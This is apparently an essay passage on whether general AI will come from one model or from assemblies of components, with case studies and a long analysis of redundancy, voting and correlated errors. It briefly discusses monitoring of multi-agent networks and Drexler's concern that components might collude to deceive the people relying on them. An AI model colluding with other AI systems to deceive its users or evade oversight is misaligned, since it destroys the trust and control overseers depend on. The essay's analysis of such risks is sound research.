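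Tomašev and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and mainly as a safety concern. A company that builds an AGI as one system can test it before release, but a patchwork might go unnoticed for some time, and nobody would clearly be responsible for what it did. They propose keeping such networks in controlled markets, with safeguards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. They are interested in how general AI may arise and how to govern it, so they do not try to prove that a patchwork would be the most accurate design.

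### The search by 950 agents

A far larger assembly than the financial assistant was used in biology in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) recounts that CRISPR, now the basis of gene-editing medicines, was first noticed as an odd repeated sequence in bacterial DNA. The company had set up a laboratory that spring to find out whether general AI models could make such discoveries more systematic. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs sort sequences by features chosen in advance, so they miss any oddity outside those features. An expert might notice such an oddity, but no expert can read billions of sequences.

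Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that nearly 950 agents running the model Claude Mythos 5 spent 21 hours searching a database of 1.94 billion clusters of similar proteins. They used more than 210 million tokens, the fragments of text a language model processes, or about 220,000 per agent. The agents found over 200,000 genes for the enzyme, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, and chose 20 for a closer look.

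The discovery depended on one agent delegating to another. SMARTmania describes how a supervising agent told a second agent to examine the DNA next to an unusual group of these enzymes. The second agent read the DNA as a string of letters and found a short sequence repeated at regular intervals. It had not been told to look for repeats. It counted them, measured the gaps, compared the pattern with known systems and the scientific literature, and wrote a report for people to review. The enzyme was already known, but apparently nobody had noticed the repeats or the partner gene beside it. Anthropic named the combination ART and does not yet know what it does.

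Biologists disagree about how much of this the agents did by themselves. Anthropic says that its scientists gave "only high-level direction", and Hindustan Times reports the company's position that people supplied the initial instructions and did the laboratory work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that ART was essentially the same finding as his own unpublished work, which he had discussed with Claude on a private account, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of taking his work deliberately. He raises the possibility that his material reached the model in training, but finds it more plausible that the search relied on considerable prior knowledge and human direction.

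Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that Yoon used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Finkelstein thinks that agents excel at drudgery when experts direct them. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed by the agents' independence, because they worked from a broad instruction and had to judge for themselves what was interesting.

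Whoever is right, people chose the family of enzymes, set the goal and ran the experiments, so the search does not qualify as a patchwork AGI even in the weaker sense. It is better evidence for dividing up a large job than for using specialists, because all the agents ran the same general model and a narrower program would probably have missed the crucial step. The task also tolerated more errors than the financial assistant's, where the client needs every figure to be right. A search for something new succeeds if one lead in 20 turns out well, and the bad leads take up only some of the biologists' time.

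### Checks and competition

For that kind of reliability, Drexler relies on existing engineering practices. Engineers test components separately, reuse proven ones, compare rival designs, ask for independent reviews and appoint a team to attack the product before anyone else does. He would have AI services do all this work too, at the same level of ability as the rest of the system. Some products already include a simple version. According to Research & Development World, Claude Science, Anthropic's software for researchers, has a coordinating agent that creates specialists for particular tasks and a reviewer that checks citations and calculations before the user sees the results.

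Drexler also holds that a system may deserve more trust than any of its components. Suppose two companies supply extractors for the assistant, and a third component compares their figures. If one extractor overstated a profit, the comparison would expose the error unless the other overstated the same profit by the same amount. Drexler's main worry is that components might collude to deceive the people who rely on them, but he considers collusion fragile and easy to disrupt as long as the components are sufficiently diverse.

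However, components can make the same mistake without colluding. Two extractors that have both learned to ignore the brackets marking a figure as a loss will both report a profit. Components therefore need to be diverse enough to avoid shared errors as well as collusion, and the economics of AI may not favour that diversity. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in the possibility that the agents in a network may be copies of one model, since copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. But they also say that their layers of safeguards will be robust if each layer's failures are largely uncorrelated with those of the others, and copies of one model are the components least likely to meet that condition.

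Drexler also considers errors that a system has never encountered before. If *N* copies of a component are in use, and developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, then the chance that any particular copy encounters a given error is at most about 1/*N*. With a million copies of the extractor in use, a new page layout might cause one faulty report before the other copies were corrected. This works even for systematic errors, but somebody has to notice the first faulty report. If nobody notices until the thousandth, a thousand clients have received wrong figures. Even with perfect reporting, if there were 10,000 undiscovered errors, each copy could encounter 0.01 of them on average. The same arithmetic applies to a single general model with a million users, so it supports wide use and quick correction more than it supports assembly.

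Drexler claims that separate, well-tested components can contribute to reliability, and Tomašev and colleagues expect no single safeguard to be sufficient, but neither source promises a flawless system. Even in the best case, where developers fix every error the first time it appears, a client receives a wrong report before each fix.

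## The case for one general model instead

The third position is that methods similar to today's can produce general AI, but the result will probably be one model rather than a collection of services. Richard Ngo made an early case for this view in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He wrote it after several conversations with Drexler, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model.

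Ngo agreed with Drexler that AI services could well replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs long before anyone built a single system that outperformed people at nearly all of them. He did not object to modules as such, but he doubted that a system in which people specified each module's function and connections could compete with one that had learned its own internal organisation.

### Tasks that do not come apart

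Ngo's first example was the essay he was writing, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. That impression came from conversations, reading and general knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how several services would share the job of understanding an idea, or how a single service that did all the understanding would pass the result to another that did the writing.

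The financial assistant has a milder version of this problem. Its extractor passes on revenue as a number, but a note forty pages later may explain that the company has changed when it counts a sale, so part of the growth comes only from the accounting change. The calculator doesn't receive that note, and the writing component can mention it only if the engineer who designed the connection included such notes. A single model that reads the whole filing might at least take the note into account.

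The non-profit organisation Ought spent several years testing how far this difficulty goes, using people instead of AI. It studied factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a hard intellectual problem by dividing it into small, self-contained tasks that can be done without knowing the whole problem. *Solving math problems by relay* describes one experiment, run between September and November 2018, in which players worked on programming problems. Each had ten minutes before handing the code and notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. They solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The relay went better when an earlier player had left a job that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

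One of the people behind the relay later said that little could be concluded from it, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software might have caused the trouble. Ought (2018) also described its experiments from that period as exploratory and did not present them as substantial evidence for or against the idea.

The following year Ought switched from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of finished answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. One is that any task of interesting complexity had turned into an extremely large tree of subtasks. Another is that if a system trained end to end could already give good answers, it made sense to use that system and concentrate on judging its answers. This was a considerable concession to Ngo's side, since Ought's own research was on decomposition.

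In Ought's new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read only 650 characters of text. Two experts who had read the whole review offered different answers, and one of them was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, each of which started the same contest again with a new judge. One tree of questions grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and after more than two months nobody had chosen an answer to the original question. Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

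Ought (2020) tested a simpler version. Experts made 49 claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert, 24 true and 25 false, and backed each claim with subclaims and quotations. Other experts added quotations against it. At least four judges assessed each step without seeing the other steps, and the claim counted as true only if every step passed. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the larger trees of subclaims, and with settings the researchers chose afterwards to keep false claims out, the method was right 69% of the time. It accepted only one false claim, but also only ten of the 24 true ones. Accuracy was 55% under another plausible setting.

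Some of the mistakes fit Ngo's argument closely. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations used to support it, the critic called the activists "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could tell they were adults, since one of the characters had finished college, but the clues were scattered and hard to condense into a short quotation.

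However, Ought's experiments put decomposition at a disadvantage by hiding most of a one-page film review from each component, which an engineer would not have to do. A current language model can process an entire annual report, so the assistant's extractor, calculator and writer could each receive the whole filing. Ought's results are therefore evidence mainly against assemblies in which each component receives only its own fragment. Even those can work if the task divides cleanly, as MAKER's long task does into single moves.

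### Learned and hand-built organisation

Ngo's second argument is about how the subsystems connect. He wrote that even on the fairly simple tasks of 2019, systems trained end to end were beating other approaches, and networks' learned internal representations were beating those designed by people. He thought this was because people are not clever enough to understand how the best cognitive structures work, and so cannot draw the boundaries between them by hand.

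Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a historical version of the argument two months later in a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods, chiefly search and learning, then overtook those programs because these methods could use ever more computing power. Sutton's lesson is about hand-built knowledge and only indirectly about assemblies. He would not object to a chess program that combines a search procedure with a learned judgement of positions, even though it has two components. The lesson counts against an assembly to the extent that the assembly depends on someone's theory of how the task should be divided.

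*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares the two approaches by testing two OpenAI systems on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The first, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 with extra training in programming and a selection procedure engineers designed for the contest. The engineers divided each problem into its official subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. Their software ran the programs on test inputs, grouped those that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups and submitted the best candidates, up to the limit of 50 per problem. In the live contest o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field, whereas choosing the submissions at random would have averaged 156.

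The second system, o3, had much more training and no such procedure. OpenAI later ran it on the same problems, and it scored 395.64, well above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned a way of checking its work roughly similar to one that engineers had built around its predecessor. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' answers.

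OpenAI also simulated contests on the website CodeForces, which rates competitors much as chess players are rated. These results separate the contributions of training and of the engineers' procedure:

| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi: extra training in programming | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
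| o1-ioi with the full hand-built procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 with no hand-built procedure | 2724 | 99.8th |

The procedure added 407 points to o1-ioi's score. Its simplest rule, which discarded any program that failed the tests supplied with the problem, accounted for 285 of those points, and the more complex steps added the other 122. o3 relied less on such procedures, but it was also a stronger model, so the comparison does not show how much of its lead came from learning its own methods. o3 also had some outside help. It ran its programs with an external tool, and for the Olympiad OpenAI generated 1,024 attempts at each problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation.

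Another result in the same paper matters for reliability. When OpenAI let o1-ioi submit all 10,000 programs for each problem, with no selection, its score rose to 362.14, just enough for gold. The model had been producing good programs that the hand-built selection procedure failed to pick out.

Hand-built procedures are still useful for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) surrounded gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, with software that generates many solutions, groups them by behaviour, ranks them and rations the submissions. The system reached gold on the 2025 problems, which no open-weight model had done before. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combined specialised training with a procedure that repeatedly refines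 the model's solutions, for both the 2025 and 2026 contests. So far, it seems that a weaker model inside an assembly reaches a given result first, and a stronger model later reaches it with less software around it.

### Olympiad mathematics

Google DeepMind made a similar change between its two attempts at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024 it entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Experts translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean and translated the proofs back. The systems needed two to three days of computation. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal result. In 2025 the company entered a version of its general model, Gemini, with Deep Think mode. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model read the official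 problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit of four and a half hours. It solved five problems and scored 35, enough for gold.

The two scores come from different exams, so the change in method matters more than the seven-point difference. With Deep Think, experts no longer had to translate problems between natural and formal language. That translation step was the kind of human-specified interface that Ngo had expected to lose out.

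This version of Gemini was partly specialized, though. Luong and Lockhart say that Google gave it additional training on theorem-proving and other problem-solving data, a collection of high-quality solutions to consult, and some hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. It also explored several lines of reasoning at once and combined them. Because it wrote its proofs in ordinary language rather than in Lean, which a program can check, the Olympiad's coordinators had to read and grade them. Google has kept working on its formal systems, and Luong and Lockhart expect the most useful mathematical agents to combine fluency in ordinary language with formally verified reasoning.

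### Protein design

In biology, specialised and general models are still competing. Designing a protein means choosing a three-dimensional shape suited to its function, then a sequence of amino acids, the protein's chemical building blocks, that will fold into that shape. Researchers have used a different specialised model for each stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* gives practical reasons against this arrangement. Each specialised model accepts only certain kinds of input, so coordinating several of them takes considerable expertise, and a new kind of information may require new software or more training. With a general model, researchers can describe the new information in the prompt. For example, when OpenAI's researchers knew which two atoms formed a bond, they included that in the prompt and asked the model how the rest of the molecule would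 fit.

In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and wrote code that generated shapes for small proteins meant to attach to them. A specialised model called SolubleMPNN then proposed the sequences, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make (Infobae, *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos*, 2026). OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, tested 322 candidates, and 35 attached to their targets. More than half of these were for one target, and another target had only one. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher success rates, although such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs before testing and on what they count as attachment.

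So the general model designed the shapes, and an assembly designed the proteins. In a separate experiment, GPT-6.2 proposed new sequences itself for small proteins whose shapes were already known, and 75 of 88 designs attached to one target and 8 of 59 to another. But OpenAI accepts that it has not yet shown that GPT can design a protein from start to finish without specialised help, according to *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

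The general models perform unevenly in tests on a computer. The first row below gives a success rate, the second an accuracy, and the last a TM-score, which measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. A TM-score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a required feature | 43.7% (internal OpenAI model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
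| Predicting how a small molecule attaches to a protein | about 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a whole structure from its sequence | 0.38 (internal OpenAI model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

Anthropic's models show the same unevenness. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) cites work by Tu and Chen in which Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the next amino acid in little-studied proteins about as well as specialised models. Other researchers asked thirteen general models to rank protein variants in 276 tasks. The best beat most predictors that use only the sequence, but not the leading specialised model. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists wonder whether such results partly reproduce the training data. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences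 research, said that key stages still need specialised systems.

For now, anyone who wants dependable results in this field would use the general model for the first two tasks in the table and ESMFold2 for the third. A score of 0.38 doesn't justify insisting on a single model. But the third row is also weak evidence for a permanent division of labour, because until recently only specialised tools handled the other two tasks.

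### What became of the specialised service

Ngo's third argument was about efficiency. People use much the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many AI services need similar faculties, combining the services in one system would probably be more efficient than building the same abilities repeatedly, and more efficient still if that system could pick up new tasks quickly without retraining. Three of the assistant's four components (the reader, the extractor and the writer) need to understand English and a fair amount of accounting.

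In a 2023 retrospective on Drexler's report, Matthew Barnett illustrated this with hypothetical prices. Suppose that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and work slowly down the list. Suppose instead that a general model costs $999 billion, and that adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion instead of $10 trillion. Barnett argued that the second case had become the realistic one because of foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt. Drexler's report understandably left them out, since it appeared only months after the idea of adapting a language model in this way became popular.

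Barnett thought specialised services could survive. General models cost more to run, so a company might adapt one to translation and then compress it as far as quality allowed, while keeping a full-sized model for work that needs breadth, such as running a business. The specialised service would then be a modified copy of a general model rather than a system built for its task from scratch. He also expected most important AI systems to be derived from a few shared models, so a fault in one of those models could appear in every system derived from it.

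Drexler revisited his report in the same year and conceded a good deal. He had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models had shown that one general technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He also thought they had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that packing many functions into one agent merely hides the complexity of the job.

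Drexler kept the framework itself. Developers still adapt general models to particular jobs through further training or instructions, and he thought this made the models better, cheaper and more reliable at those jobs. He thought general ability makes a focused role easier to fill. He also argued that jobs that really differ keep their structure wherever they are done, so a single opaque system has to recreate that structure internally, where nobody can inspect it.

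By this stage the two sides disagreed about less than they had in 2019. Events have favoured Ngo on where broad ability comes from, because developers got it by training one model on almost everything, not by accumulating services. Drexler has been closer to right about how people then use that ability. None of the contests above directly tests his remaining claim, that dividing work into roles improves reliability, because they measure how many problems a system solves, not how often it can be trusted.

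### Who does the coordinating

Ngo also argued that even if every component works well within its limits, deciding which of them to use, and in what order, for a task that nobody foresaw would require a broad understanding of the world. When a client asks the financial assistant to value a mine, for example, some part of the system has to work out that the answer depends on geology, metal prices and the risk of losing a licence. A system that can do this for any request is already general. If Ngo is right, assembly does not produce general intelligence from narrow parts, because one of the parts must already be general.

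Ngo guessed Drexler would reply that the overseer could also consist of limited services. The dispute would then return to how well such a division can compete. Practice so far supports Ngo's view. The supervising agent in Anthropic's search for new enzymes was a copy of the same general model as the agents it directed. But an overseer needs breadth more than skill. It can identify a question as geological without being good at geology, so specialised components may still improve the result considerably.

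Edward Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, thinks that general models lack coordination. In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2026), he treats a language model as a vast store of patterns that is necessary for general AI but not sufficient. A separate layer has to draw out the relevant patterns, check that the model's reasoning supports its answer, record what it has concluded and why, and decide when to assert something, revise it or decline to answer. He thinks that adding more agents without such a layer adds disorder.

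One of Chang's tests gave models 100 mathematics problems with misleading hints. GPT-3.5 never adopted a false hint, which he attributes to its inability to justify one. GPT-4o did so 4.2% of the time and GPT-5.1 11.4%. He then added a judge that compared the model's reasoning with its final answer, without access to the correct answer, and made the model try again if the two conflicted. The rate fell to zero. The system still accepted 88% of the valid hints but missed the other 12%. GPT-5.1's original rate is uncertain because Chang also gives 11.4% as the share of these failures in which the model's own working had reached the right answer.

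Chang's other evidence comes from questions about cause and effect. On questions about which things tend to occur together, all the leading models scored at least 96% on a measure he calls safety. On counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different, GPT-4-Turbo scored 75% and the more capable GPT-5.2 only 20%, largely because it hedged. Chang predicts that scaling and training on reasoning will not bring this gap to within ten points in any model without an external coordination layer, and his central claim would be false if they did.

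Few people in this debate say so plainly what would change their minds, but his prediction rests on little evidence. It draws on only two models and 100 counterfactual questions, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. The example of o3 also counts against it, because training alone gave that model a method of checking that engineers had previously supplied from outside. Checking is easier in programming, where a program can be run and its output compared. Nobody can rerun history to settle a counterfactual. But if training can teach a model to check itself in one domain, it may do so in others.

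Chang's argument for keeping a record has firmer support. GPT-6 Astra's score in ARC Prize's games depended heavily on the software that preserved its reasoning, even though that software is a very thin coordination layer.

### General models in narrow roles

Judging by published examples such as Anthropic's enzyme search and Claude Science, most current assemblies consist of general models in narrow roles. Specialised components are still used where they do a particular job better or more predictably. SolubleMPNN and Lean are examples, and an ordinary calculator will remain one for working out growth rates.

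This changes the original question, which was whether narrow components could add up to a general system. The main component in these assemblies can already attempt almost any task on its own. Voss's complaint that an assembly has only its designers' ingenuity to draw on is therefore much weaker, but his complaint about errors is as strong as before. The remaining question is whether a general model that makes mistakes becomes more reliable when engineers divide its work into roles and add tools and checks.

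The series formula would still apply if one model did the whole job. A model that reads a filing, extracts the figures, works out the growth and writes the report still performs four steps in succession, and any of them can go wrong. It is less likely to lose the note on page 90 between steps, which is a real advantage. But unless it writes down the revenue figure before using it, nobody can check that figure against the filing, and it is hard to tell from a wrong report where the mistake occurred.

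Separate roles restore those points of inspection. An engineer can test the extractor on a thousand filings with known figures, which is much easier than testing everything a general model might be asked to do. The drawback, as Barnett noticed, is that when one model fills every role, the components that are supposed to catch each other's mistakes have the same training. A model that overlooks the brackets around a loss when it extracts the figures may well overlook them again when it checks the figures.

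## Redundant components and shared mistakes

Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If they decide by majority vote, the group is wrong only when at least two of them are. The probability that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.1³, or 0.1%. The group is therefore wrong only 2.8% of the time. With five voters, the error rate is 0.9%, and it approaches zero as the group grows.

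For a majority vote to reduce errors, each voter must be right more often than not. If three people are each wrong 60% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is wrong 65% of the time. The voters' mistakes must also be independent. If three people are each wrong 10% of the time but always err together, their majority is also wrong 10% of the time.

Components can vote in the same way. The financial assistant could run its extractor three times on each filing and accept any revenue figure that at least two runs agree on. Voting can catch more errors in numbers than in yes-or-no answers, because two faulty runs may return different wrong figures. With no majority, the assistant can ask a person to check the filing. If each run is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the assistant will accept a wrong figure for at most 2.8% of filings.

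Something has to count the votes, though, and that component may fail as well.

### Majority gates that fail

In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann asked whether a machine could compute reliably if every part sometimes failed, including the parts that counted the votes. His basic component is a majority gate, which receives three signals, each 0 or 1, and outputs the value that at least two of them share. With probability *e*, the gate malfunctions and outputs the opposite value.

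Suppose that the three inputs ought to be the same, and that each is wrong with probability *h*, independently of the others. By the voters' arithmetic, most of the inputs are wrong with probability 3h² − 2h³. The output is wrong if most of the inputs are wrong and the gate works, or if most of them are right and the gate malfunctions. Adding the two probabilities gives

output error = e + (1 − 2e)(3h² − 2h³)

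If a gate fails once in a hundred operations (*e* = 0.01) and its inputs are each wrong 10% of the time, its output is wrong 3.7% of the time. Feeding the outputs of three such arrangements into another gate of the same kind reduces the error to 1.4%. Another round reduces it to 1.06%, and with further rounds it settles at 1.03%.

The level at which it settles is the value of *h* for which the output error equals the input error. Apart from h = ½, the solutions are

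h = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e)))

The smaller one is roughly e + 3e² when *e* is small. If *e* is below 1/6, repeated voting brings any error rate under 50% to this level and holds it there. If *e* is 1/6 or more, the expression under the root is zero or negative, so no stable level below 50% exists, and each round of voting raises any error rate below 50%. With gates that fail 20% of the time, an input error of 10% becomes 22%, then 27%, and gradually approaches 50%, where the output carries no information about the input.

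Later work confirmed and extended this limit. According to *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007), Hajek and Weller were the first to establish the exact threshold for gates with three inputs. Sun (2025) analyzed gates with more inputs in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*. A five-input gate can fail up to about 23% of the time before voting stops helping, and with enough inputs, any failure rate below one half is tolerable.

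Adding more voters cannot push the output error below *e*, the error rate of a single component. As von Neumann pointed out, the answer comes out of one final component, and the system cannot be more reliable than that component. If each gate fails 1% of the time, the result is wrong at least 1% of the time.

How much this limit matters for an AI system depends on what compares the outputs. If an ordinary program compares three revenue figures, *e* is close to zero and the limit hardly matters. But if a language model reads three draft reports and chooses one, the error rate of the whole assistant can't fall below the rate at which the model chooses wrongly.

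### The price in components

The formula covers gates that only restore a signal. A gate that computes can have inputs that differ even when all are correct, so a majority vote among them cannot remove errors, and its output can be wrong with probability up to *e* + 3*h*. Von Neumann therefore followed the computing gates with voting gates to stop errors from building up from step to step. His proof for a whole circuit built this way requires *e* to be below 0.73%, so it does not cover gates that fail 1% of the time. He noted that more rounds of voting at each step would raise this limit, though never above 1/6 for three-input gates.

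The design is impractical because each additional step in the longest chain roughly triples the number of components. The three inputs to a vote must come from separate copies of everything before it. A calculation 160 steps deep, which von Neumann did not think excessive, would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many components as it would without voting. That factor is larger than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

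His alternative replaces every wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle represents yes if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal, and no if at most 7% do. No single gate produces the answer, so the last gate's error rate no longer limits the machine's reliability, and a large enough bundle makes the error as small as anyone likes. For a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes to run eight hours between errors, using gates that fail 0.5% of the time, he calculated that each bundle would need 14,000 wires and that the number of gates would grow by three times that factor. Making the bundles a quarter larger would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable. He considered the scheme impractical with the technology of his day, though not for nerves. Gács (1986) likewise holds that reliable computing with unreliable components must use massive parallelism, because stored information decays unless the machine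 actively maintains it.

Most of this overhead arises because von Neumann trusted no component. An assembly of AI models can usually rely on a conventional program to count votes. That program can pass one agreed result to all three runs of the next step, so a chain of a hundred steps needs only three times as many runs as it would without voting, not 3¹⁰⁰ times as many. This overhead is manageable for AI. How much AI components gain from voting depends on whether their failures are independent, as von Neumann initially assumed. He said it would be much more realistic to let failures depend on one another.

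### Answers that need not match

A vote also requires answers that a program can compare. In "Reliability amplification" (2016), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to extend redundancy to AI systems in general. He wanted to combine many weak agents into a stronger one but saw that this would multiply their failures, as in any series system. The standard remedy in computing is to do everything three times and take the majority answer. This takes three times the computation and reduces an error rate of ε to the order of ε², so 1% becomes about 0.03%.

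Voting works for a revenue figure but not for the report about it. If the assistant's writing subsystem produces three summaries of a company's year, all three may be good, but no two will match, so none gets a majority. Choosing the most typical one may discard the only summary that mentions an important accounting change. Voting on each paragraph separately may produce a summary that attributes the growth to higher prices in one place and to an acquisition in another.

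Christiano proposed approval voting instead. Copies of the agent judge whether a proposed output is acceptable, and the system uses one that enough of them approve. Two good answers can therefore differ and both be approved. On a long task, the agents must also agree on what they have done so far, or have a way for a third agent to arbitrate when two of them disagree. He called the scheme considerably more subtle than ordinary redundant computation.

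Unlike comparing two numbers, approving an answer takes judgement, and a copy may overlook omissions in another's summary that it would have made in its own. Approval voting therefore protects against an agent that occasionally goes wrong, but when an input misleads most of the copies, most of them will approve the same bad answer.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Duplicate hardware works well because physical parts wear out more or less independently, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns against assuming the same of design faults. Two copies of a program contain the same faults. N-version programming, which dates from 1978, is meant to avoid this. Several programmers or teams separately write their own versions of a program from one specification, and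 the system runs all the versions and takes the majority result. This costs roughly N times as much as writing a single program, so it mainly interested builders of safety-critical systems.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program that had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million inputs.

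Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level, but stressed that they had studied only one problem. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it.

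Voting would still have helped. An average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. The counts of joint failures imply that two or more members of an average trio failed on about 37, so a vote among three programs would have cut the failure rate by a factor of 19. Anyone who calculated the trio's reliability by assuming independent failures would have expected a factor of several hundred. The average trio was also less reliable than the six individual programs that never failed.

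Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the experiment's failures to the faults that caused them. They concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would have prevented few of the faults that made programs fail together.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has revived the idea, and that people have started to experiment with many versions of one program. But if a single language model writes all the versions, there is less reason to expect their mistakes to be independent than there was with versions written by 27 students.

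### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985) that programs can fail together even when their programmers have no contact, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Nobody suggested that the students had copied from each other.

Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular input. If two people write programs separately, both programs fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs,

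probability that both fail = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If some inputs are more difficult than others, programs that fail independently on each input still fail together more often than the product of their average failure rates would predict, because the difficult inputs make all of them more likely to fail. The product is accurate only if every input is equally difficult.

For example, suppose that 1% of filings are badly scanned, and that any extractor misreads half of these and none of the others. Each extractor then fails on 0.5% of filings. If their failures were independent, two extractors would both fail on one filing in 40,000, but in fact they both fail on one in 400. A vote among three extractors gains nothing, because the majority may still be wrong on half of the bad scans. If each extractor misread 80% of the bad scans, the vote could be wrong on 90% of them.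 Voting removes errors on inputs that most components get right, but adds errors on inputs that most get wrong. MAKER's voting therefore works only if there is no move that most of the voters get wrong.

The same account covers different kinds of error within one component. Suppose an extractor misreads 10% of filings, 2% because they use a layout it always misreads and 8% at random. Voting among three runs cuts the error rate to about 3.9%. More runs bring it closer to 2% but not below, since every run misreads that layout.

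Identical copies are the extreme case. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two units for measuring its movement, one active and one backup, with identical hardware and software. The software came from the slower Ariane 4, and the new rocket's higher horizontal speed led to a number too large for the space the programmers had allotted to it. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit did the same within a tenth of a second. The flight computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and steered the rocket so sharply that it broke apart. The official inquiry's report, *Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure* (1996), criticised a culture of guarding only against random hardware faults. The backup could have helped if a wire had broken in the active unit, but not when both units received an input that neither could handle.

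### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models from different companies differ, but they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random picks.

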